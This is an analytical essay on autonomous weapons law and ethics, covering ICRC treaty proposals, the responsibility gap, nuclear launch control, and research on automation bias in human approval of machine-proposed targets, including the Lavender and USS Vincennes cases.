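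A cruise missile that flies 800 km at 800 km/h takes an hour, twice as long as the search in the hospital example, so the age of the judgement cannot be the only difference between cruise missiles and loitering munitions. The cruise missile goes to one building, which the planner can study for days to learn when the street outside is empty and time the strike accordingly. The planner of a loitering munition needs the same information about every spot in the search area. Some cruise missiles, such as the SLAM-ER, can choose a target after reaching their area of operations, and here they should be grouped with loitering munitions. *Killer Robots* (Robert Sparrow, 2007), a philosophical article about responsibility, mentions the SLAM-ER's ability to do this.

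Mines are the best counterexample, because a mine can wait for years and the law still permits those that vehicles set off. But states have repeatedly found that the general rules were not enough for mines. The ICRC traces this back to 1907, when a treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. A 1996 protocol added rules on fencing, monitoring and how long landmines may stay active, and a 1997 treaty banned mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. The treaty on cluster munitions similarly exempts a weapon only if, among other things, it releases fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which seeks a single target object and has both self-destruct and self-deactivation features.

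These treaties apply the second option in the argument's last step by limiting the weapon where nobody can judge close to the attack. They also count against the claim that existing IHL already contains the limits, since states would then hardly have needed separate treaties for mines.

The comparison therefore shows that a person need not always judge shortly before the strike, but it supports the either/or version of the claim. Whether an earlier judgement is still valid depends on how much time has passed, the size of the area, and how quickly objects of the chosen type can gain or lose protection.

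### Dignity

Some people object to autonomous weapons even when the weapons comply with the law. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, argues that an autonomous weapon that targets people reduces them to data and lets a machine process determine who lives and who dies (AFP interview, republished in HeadTopics as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" (The Straits Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*).

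Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires at least that somebody accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. If nobody does, he says, armies treat their enemies like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he claimed, among other things, that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect.

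But a gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks respect requires attention to each victim, since much of ordinary warfare would fail that test.

Sparrow condemns anti-personnel mines on the ground that nobody takes responsibility for who dies. He can still use that ground to distinguish shelling a trench from sending out a weapon to look for people. An officer who orders the shelling has decided that the people who are there now may be killed, even without seeing them, while an officer who sends out the weapon has decided only that anyone who fits a description may be killed. The difference is real but one of degree, and people will disagree about how much it matters.

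The dignity argument has a narrow scope. It gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles, and it is hard to apply to tanks. When a machine selects a tank as its target, the crew die just as surely as a man on foot would, and it is not obvious why being inside a vehicle should make the machine's choice more respectful of them.

Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war, refers to "the dictates of public conscience". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes a meeting where participants used the clause to ask whether machines may have power over life and death. In an Ipsos survey of 18,795 people in 26 countries, six in ten opposed developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Reuters' *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars*. Human Rights Watch and the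 Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published the survey, which dates from 2019, before most people had seen footage of drone warfare in Ukraine.

### Responsibility for an unlawful killing

The most discussed moral argument concerns what philosophers call the responsibility gap. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does not malfunction. It understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

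Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can act in ways they could neither predict nor control. The commander did not control the machine's choice either, and the more the choice is the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish the commander for it. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who is too independent for the adults in charge to control but cannot bear full responsibility. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who will take the blame.

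Sparrow limited this conclusion to future systems. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery and other long-range weapons that may go astray, in that the officer who fires them remains responsible. A munition that dives on anything with a certain radar signal makes no choices in Sparrow's sense. His argument therefore does not show that armies should give up such munitions, although people often cite it as if it did.

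The usual reply is that commanders remain answerable whatever the weapon does, because, as the ICRC says, a human always makes the decision to launch. This reply is convincing when a commander was careless, for example by launching without knowing what else might match the target profile, but weaker when the commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still killed the wrong people. The state may then owe compensation, but no individual has committed a crime. The same happens with shells that fall short, and Sparrow accepts that accidents occur in war. He objects to weapons for which no one is normally to blame when they kill the wrong people.

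Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Blaming an officer who has volunteered is less unfair. But volunteering gives the officer little extra control over the weapon, so victims are no safer unless the prospect of blame makes the officer more careful about where and when to use it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* denies that the responsibility gap exists and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

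Requiring a person to approve each attack would close the gap, as Sparrow grants for the short to medium term. He did not expect this to last, because combat would leave people too little time to decide and enemies would attack the radio links. An army whose weapons could fight without approval would therefore gain an advantage. Reports that Russia's V2U can find targets under jamming suggest that he was right about the pressure from attacks on radio links.

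### Whether machines would err less

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is known for arguing that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Supporters of this view argued in 2019, according to a Reuters summary, that machines would be more precise, feel neither fear nor vengeance, and kill fewer civilians. If they are right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more deaths.

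An autonomous weapon could plausibly show more restraint than a soldier in some situations. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at an approaching car because waiting could get him killed. A machine has no life to protect, so its commander can set it to wait for stronger evidence. But it also has no compassion, as Yves Daccord objected when he was the ICRC's director-general. A soldier may hold fire out of pity even when the rules allow him to shoot.

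Average error rates also don't show how errors are distributed. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech he gave as ICRC president, Peter Maurer imagined a weapon whose sensor confuses civilian buses with troop transports and strikes all the buses over a wide area. A soldier who makes the same mistake hits one bus, and the next soldier may notice the mistake. Every copy of a weapon shares its faults, so a low average error rate doesn't rule out a disaster that happens only when many buses are on the road.

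Even if a machine recognised civilians better than soldiers do, it would not have to decide alone. As an invented example, suppose a person wrongly approves 5% of the civilian objects that come up as possible targets, and the machine wrongly approves 2%. If an attack needs both to agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of the civilian objects would be approved. The army would miss some lawful targets as a result, and requiring both to agree would protect civilians less if the operator saw the machine's answer first and tended to follow it. Still, Arkin's argument is a better reason to let machines call off attacks than to let them start attacks without a person.

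### The decisions one by one

The legal and moral arguments for human control are stronger for some decisions in an attack than for others. The table shows who has asked for a person to make each decision, and what remains in dispute.

| Decision | Who would keep it with a person | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Broad agreement, including China | Whether to allow only objects that are military by nature |
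| Attacks on people | ICRC and Stop Killer Robots | Whether to ban weapons that select people |
| Expected civilian harm | United States and ICRC, for every weapon | Whether an assessment before launch is enough |
| Area and duration | ICRC, for every weapon | How detailed the limits should be; China resists detail |
| Individual target | ICRC for people; Article 36 for objects too, if each strike counts as an attack | Whether choosing a class of objects is enough |
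| Changes to the mission | Belgium and France | Whether the weapon may adapt within limits people have set |
| Renewed attack | Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC, through a limit on the number of attacks | Whether a general limit on scale is enough |

**Type of target.** A person should choose the type of target because every later step depends on it. For example, a bus that carried troops an hour ago can look the same after they get off. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian if there is doubt. A picture of the bus wouldn't show an operator how it had been used, so asking for approval would achieve little unless someone had watched the soldiers get off and could tell the operator. It is safer to leave buses out of the target profile and attack one only when a person has current information about it.

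**Attacks on people.** Human targets are harder still because their status can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands. To a sensor, he may look much like a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France regard it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to talk. Wounded soldiers may lie still or wave incoherently in pain.

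A group of autonomous weapons that keeps seeking out people, and cannot recognise that they are helpless, could kill everyone who tries to surrender. Artillery crews can't see a soldier surrender either, and IHL does not forbid them to shell a trench because someone in it may be about to give up, but their shells do not search for survivors. In the ICRC's view, using these autonomous weapons on a large scale may break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A person would therefore have to select each human target shortly before the attack and be able to see what the target is doing. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds the risk of algorithmic bias. This risk is more serious when the targets are people rather than tanks, because a profile of a fighter has to rely on features that civilians share.

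**Expected civilian harm.** Software can estimate how many people are within range of an explosion. Deciding whether that number is excessive compared with the military advantage requires a value judgement, and few militaries claim that a machine can make it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser hold that nobody can turn moral reasoning into code at all, according to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects their view. A person can make the value judgement before launch if the area is empty and likely to stay so, but in a town the estimate may be worthless after half an hour.

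A person should set the area and duration of a weapon's search, and no machine should be able to widen that area. These limits largely determine how many relevant changes can occur after the person has judged the attack acceptable. Suppose, using an invented rate, that one such change happens per 10 square kilometres per hour, such as a family stopping beside a military vehicle. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for 30 minutes would face five changes on average. If the commander cuts both limits to a fifth, to 20 square kilometres and 6 minutes, the average falls to a twenty-fifth, or 0.2. Real changes cluster around roads and towns, so a commander who knows the map can reduce the average further by choosing where the area lies.

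Requiring a person to choose each target would be too strict for missile defence. An incoming missile cannot surrender, carries no passengers and will not become a civilian object in its last seconds of flight. Gisel considers the risks relatively limited on the high seas when the missiles have identifiable signatures. The crew's judgement when activating the system stays valid as long as the radar does not mistake an airliner for a missile.

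A weapon that searches for radars on land is less safe. Gisel mentions that it might dive on a radar mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. The radar is a proper target, but whether the attack is lawful depends on what is underneath. Sari argues that nobody can fully verify an object before knowing which object it is, and that argument applies most strongly here. Where civilians may be nearby, a person should see the particular radar before the weapon attacks it, or the weapon should not search there.

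A person should approve any change to the limits of a weapon's mission. If a weapon can alter its own target profile or search area, the judgement made at launch no longer applies to what it does. The ICRC considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning after activation changes how it selects targets, and it wants states to repeat the legal review whenever such a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Israel sensibly distinguishes between a weapon adapting within its limits and changing those limits. Nobody needs to approve a new flight path around a storm, but whoever approves a change to the limits should know as much as the person who set them. A separate problem is how long the original authorisation should last if that person cannot reach the weapon.

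**Renewed attack.** A person should make a new judgement before a second strike, because the first changes the scene and may already have achieved the objective. If states adopt Norway's limit on the number of attacks, it should apply to a group of weapons as well as to each one, because twelve munitions that each attack once could otherwise hit the same vehicle twelve times. A close-in gun is again an exception, because a crew that had to authorise every burst could lose the ship to a second missile.

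### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons that target people. In August 2026 it proposed to outlaw any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that otherwise represents people. The quoted wording resembles the description of an anti-personnel mine.

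All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. States would also have to limit the duration, area and number of attacks, and use the weapons only where there are no civilians. As far as feasible, a person would supervise the weapon and be able to stop it. If that were not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC has changed its position. Daccord told Reuters in 2019 that "we should not go for banning" and that a human should be able to intervene at any time. By August 2021, the ICRC wanted states to prohibit some types of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest (*Autonomous weapons*, 2021). The current proposals are stricter about targets than Daccord was, but more flexible about intervention.

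The ban on targeting people depends on what triggers the weapon. A munition that recognises tanks could lawfully kill the crew inside, but a sentry gun that recognises people on foot would be illegal even in a desert without civilians. The ICRC defends this distinction by noting that states have restricted other weapons, including mines, exploding bullets and blinding lasers, more tightly when they are aimed at people. It also argues that bans work best before armies have the weapon. The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because no army had to give up weapons it already used.

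Some reasons for a ban concern uses outside war. The ICRC expects that police forces would start using such weapons if they existed, although human rights law permits police to use force only as a last resort. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminal organisations will get hold of them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants to prohibit weapons that target people.

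Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is sufficient, The Straits Times reports. They say international humanitarian law (IHL) already forbids attacking a surrendering soldier, so a ban would newly prohibit only attacks that are lawful today. The ICRC nearly concedes that such attacks exist, since it says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, not that there are none. An army whose radios are jammed during a night infantry attack could reasonably want a weapon that fires at anyone crossing a stretch of fenced, empty ground. A ban would remove that option to prevent many worse uses. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often soldiers would use the weapon only on such ground if it were allowed.

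The restriction to objects that are military by nature has a different drawback. Armed groups own few tanks and radars and often fight from pickup trucks, so the rule would make autonomous weapons much less useful against them. It might also encourage regular armies to move soldiers in civilian vehicles. The ICRC responds that a weapon set to attack repurposed utility trucks carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. This argument is strong while sensors can recognise the truck but not its occupants. An army could still attack such trucks with weapons that require a person to choose each target.

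Limiting the types of target to military objects such as tanks does not protect civilians near them. To protect those civilians, the proposals require that none be present where the weapon is used. This is probably the hardest rule for states to accept, because it would exclude most cities and many roads, where much of modern war takes place. Without it, a truck carrying a radar would remain a permitted type of target even after driving into a hospital courtyard, where an attack could be disastrous.

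States might also evade a ban or withdraw from it. A software update could turn a drone that looks for vehicles into one that looks for people, and outsiders would find the change hard to detect. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the mine-ban treaty because of threats from Russia, according to The Straits Times. This suggests that even a widely accepted ban can weaken when governments feel unsafe. But a flawed ban can still reduce harm. The ICRC credits the mine-ban treaty with a vast decrease in the number of victims.

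The proposals have not become law. The July 2026 draft of the Geneva report did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC complained at the time. At the Review Conference in November, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, although 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog in December, again calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

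### Nuclear weapons

Rival powers agree most openly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point.

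The statement is a political commitment between two governments, without definitions or inspections. Russia was not part of it.

A related principle appears in American law. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which AGORA's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* lists as enacted, states a policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. One of these safeguards is the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is equivalent to requiring a person's approval for other weapons, so a system that would launch unless someone stopped it would violate the principle.

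The section is weaker than some descriptions suggest. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says the section directs that nuclear weapons remain under meaningful human control, but the policy sentence it quotes does not contain that phrase. That sentence states what AI "should not" do and prohibits no particular system. A Senate bill would go further by forbidding the Department of Defense to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

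Agreement is probably easier on nuclear launch decisions because governments give up so little by keeping them with a person. They expect to make such a decision rarely, if ever, and a few people at the top already reserve it for themselves. No general wants to lose the authority to start or prevent a nuclear war to a machine. Leaders also have some time to think, because a long-range nuclear missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, whereas a warship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile.

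Even if a president makes the final decision, software could still make some of the important judgements behind it. Sparrow gave the example of fighter pilots, who rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. If the computer is wrong, the pilot still makes the decision, but on false information. A president who has minutes to respond to a reported attack is in the same position if software produced the report. Neither the Lima statement nor the quoted American policy requires a person to check such a warning before it reaches the president.

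## Approving each attack before it happens

An operator who looks at a picture of a vehicle and presses a button has approved an attack, just as a president who orders a launch because of a false warning has approved it. Whether that approval was also a decision depends on what the operator knew, how much time they had, whether they could judge what they saw, and whether they were free to refuse.

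In the invented case of the twelve loitering munitions, the operator gets a location, an image from the munition proposing the attack, and 15 seconds to decide. If a bad camera angle leads the software to classify a fire engine as a missile launcher, the operator may make the same mistake. Checking the target independently requires another source, such as a second drone, a patrol or a map of protected sites, which takes time to consult. If looking up the location takes 40 seconds, even a conscientious operator cannot do it in 15.

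A competent operator can recognise a launcher from above and knows when the software tends to fail, such as at dusk or in snow. If each attack needs approval, an operator can refuse by doing nothing. An army can still discourage refusal, for example by making officers explain every refusal in writing but not their approvals.

Armies buy targeting software partly to save labour, but the people it replaces used to supply independent information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an American corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps to identify targets. With 20 people, the corps matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 presumably did routine work that software does better, but some may have been able to notice that a report was out of date.

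### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. An operator who approves an attack on a bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier makes what psychologists call an error of commission. An operator who overlooks the children beside a real troop carrier because the software marks only vehicles makes an error of omission. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement.

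Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested whether people accept wrong advice in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people played a "sensor-to-shooter" game, choosing which enemy units to attack and which friendly units to use. In some rounds the software only organised information, such as the distances between units, and in others it recommended what to do. The software was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

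When the software was right, people decided faster than they did without help. When the 80% version was wrong, its recommendations reduced their accuracy more than badly organised information did. When the 60% version was wrong, both kinds of help made decisions worse. The researchers advised designers to let users inspect the raw data if they cannot guarantee reliable recommendations. The study had only 18 participants, but the advice fits other findings. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, concluded that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

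So a more accurate machine can make human approval a weaker check, though the result may still be safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine is wrong in 20% of its proposals and its wary operator catches half of the mistakes. Wrong targets are then approved in 10% of cases. Another machine is wrong in 2% of its proposals and its trusting operator catches only a tenth of the mistakes, so wrong targets are approved in 1.8% of cases. The second arrangement is much safer, even though its operator adds almost no protection. An army could reasonably prefer it, but should not count the operator as a second safeguard.

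### When a machine disagrees

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) measured how often people defer to a machine whose advice carries no information. The researchers reminded participants in a simulated drone mission that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which it had shown and state how confident they were. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

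The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with people half the time, whether they were right or wrong. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. The 423 people in the second experiment, which was online, did so in 67.3%.

An adviser who disagrees at random is wrong as often as the other person is right. Participants in the first experiment were initially right in 72.1% of cases, so giving way to every objection would have reduced their accuracy to about 28%. After the robot disagreed, they were right in 53.8% of cases, partly because they gave way more readily when their first answer had been wrong. In the second experiment, accuracy fell from 65% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

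The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement contained no information.

It is debatable whether all of this is bias. The robot had said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told the participants how often it did, and they never learned whether an answer had been right. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and anyone who believes that should often defer to it. But a real operator may also never learn whether a decision was right, because a strike can destroy the evidence of who was in the vehicle.

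The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble military target identification. Participants also had nothing to check, because the mark on the image had disappeared. The results are therefore most relevant to an operator who has only a vague impression of the target and a machine's assessment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. Three features of the wings and tail gave the answer, so participants had something they could check. In each of ten rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be right or wrong, from what they believed was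 an algorithm or a human analyst. They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

The main finding is that people's response to an algorithm's advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answer about 20% of the time after receiving the advice. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew a little more and fell to 16% for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a sign of beginners' overconfidence. However, few respondents were near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both questions testing knowledge of AI correctly.

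Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was sometimes correct. Many participants also had good reason to follow it, because they did little better than chance on their own. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they identified an average of 2.65 of 5 aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. An army gains little by asking someone who cannot do the task to approve an attack.

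When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, participants changed their answers more often after advice from a human analyst than after advice from an algorithm. Some apparent deference to machines is therefore probably deference to any adviser who seems to know better, and replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove that deference.

### Cadets and officers

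More recent studies have tested military personnel, though mostly cadets. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0%. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the comparison group.

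The last figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm and the cadet agreed, although Kahn and colleagues describe it as covering rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and got an algorithm's advice in about 44% of them. That makes roughly 520 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the paper's calculation. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the algorithm confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice.

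The 3.9% looks too reassuring because the same total also includes rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice is wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that cadets follow it 8.3% of the time, still well below the public's 18.2%.

The reason is less clear. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and combat decisions, but it also selects them. They were already better at the task in practice, with 77% correct against 52% for the public, though the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. The cadets were volunteers at a computer, and the experiment did not test them after 30 hours without sleep. It also did not test whether they would miss something the algorithm failed to mention.

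Experience may not protect people against that second error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A veteran who has often seen a system work may have good reason to rely on it, and so may have stopped looking for what it leaves out.

Cadets seem easier to sway on moral questions than on the shape of a wing. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with a robot or human assistant. They then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 changed their answer. When the assistant next advised them to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

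The robot and the human had almost the same influence (49% and 48% of cadets changed their answer after the first advice). No group answered the question a second time without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the result matters for approval because the person approving an attack can't look up whether it is proportionate. If software presents an attack in terms of the soldiers it would save, that person may weigh civilian deaths differently than they would alone.

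Approval is also supposed to ensure that someone takes responsibility. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), reports that the AI's behaviour influenced their decisions and that they felt less responsible when they worked with it. A law can still hold such a person accountable, but someone who feels less responsible is likely to check an attack less carefully before approving it.

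There is less evidence from serving officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, remained under some human control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. However, the officers were describing which systems they would trust, not approving targets. People who express sensible views about software in a questionnaire may still approve its proposals without checking them when they have already reviewed dozens in one night.

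### Lavender

The best-known case of alleged rubber-stamping in war involves Lavender, which is software and not a weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, dealt with dozens a day, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

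The officers said a manual review of several hundred cases had found Lavender right about 90% of the time. For suspected junior militants, they said, the main remaining check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement published by The Guardian. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the output is not a list of people the military may attack. According to the military, its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own restrictions.

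Kahn and colleagues also think the early accounts of approvals taking seconds were probably wrong, as they write in a footnote based on later reporting by The Washington Post. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement.

What the officers say they did is hard to reconcile with the directives analysts were supposed to follow, though both accounts could be accurate if practice departed from the rules. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the military's records.

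The dispute over how many seconds analysts spent also draws attention away from what they could check. If the officers' account is right, checking a target's sex could reveal that the software had wrongly marked a woman, but not that it had wrongly marked a man. An analyst could have spent an hour on that check without catching more mistakes. But 20 seconds might be enough to confirm a target that other analysts had already investigated for weeks. Anyone judging such an approval needs to know what information the analyst opened and whether any of it came from a source the software had not used.

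If Kahn and colleagues are right about the commanders, better-trained analysts would not have solved the problem. They point out that commanders can order personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An analyst who follows such an order isn't showing automation bias. The important decision is then to accept a known error rate, which a senior officer does long before any target appears on a screen.

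### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles against them. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and the captain had it shot down about seven minutes after take-off.

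The U.S. Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code associated with military aircraft. The investigators blamed stress and concluded that crew members who expected an attack had unconsciously distorted the data.

Aegis supplied correct readings of the aircraft's altitude and code, but people had to conclude from them what the aircraft was. The displays made this harder because the large screens did not show altitude, which the crew had to read from smaller ones. Kahn and colleagues therefore probably go too far in presenting the case as algorithm aversion, in which the system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the result. But the case clearly refutes the assumption that adding a person removes error,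 since a person authorised this attack with access to correct data, and the error was human.

Crews of American Patriot missile batteries made roughly the opposite mistake in 2003. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an automated aid made an error in two accidents that killed three people, and the established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. A rule to trust the machine more would have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2003, and a rule to trust it less would have had the reverse effect.

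Requiring a person's judgment to match the data before anyone fires might have helped in both cases. On the Vincennes, the system could have warned the captain that an aircraft reported as diving was in fact climbing. The drawback is that a fighter can also climb, and can transmit a civilian code to disguise itself, so a ship that always held fire after such a warning would be easy to deceive. But a captain who saw the contradiction could at least ask someone to read the altitude again.

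The captain of the USS Sides, an American frigate nearby, followed the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. The two captains' disagreement suggests that human approval is not equally reliable in all circumstances. The Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats, and its captain was under less pressure to see an attack. A second opinion from someone outside the fight might have been more useful than one from another anxious person in the same room.

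### Remedies

Many proposals are meant to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before any advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced excessive trust in AI, although the task was planning healthy meals.

Having operators make a first judgement before they hear the machine's opinion is evidently not enough. Participants in the drone experiments did this, and most of them still gave way when the robot disagreed. Recording the first judgement is useful mainly because an army can attach a rule to it. For instance, if the operator first answers "civilian", the machine's opinion alone should not be enough to change that answer to "target". Someone would have to produce new information. The army would lose some lawful targets,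 but operators could no longer abandon a correct first answer just because a machine disagreed.

An operator who approves attacks cannot easily judge a vehicle without being influenced by the software. Hiding the label achieves little, because the operator sees only vehicles the software has proposed, so everything on the screen is already a suspected target. The operator would also need to see ordinary traffic that the software had not proposed.

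Showing the software's level of certainty helps only if that level is accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets would presumably have responded to a manufacturer's exaggerated description as well. In the nine-country survey, people who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to the description.

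A certainty figure for each target would be more useful than a general description of the software, provided somebody has tested the figure's accuracy. If the software gives 90% certainty for each of 1,000 vehicles, it should have identified about 900 of them correctly. An army can check this on a training range, but it is much harder to check in a war, where the enemy disguises vehicles and nobody inspects most of the wrecks.

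According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias supports designs that make people verify an answer for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, "launcher identified by its shape" sounds like a reason but gives the operator nothing new to check.

Another weakness is that people overlook what they rarely see, which planted test cases can address. In an experiment modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An operator whose software is nearly always right also sees errors only rarely. Airports deal with this problem by adding pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Armies could insert false proposals, such as an ambulance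 labelled as a launcher, and count how many the operator refuses.

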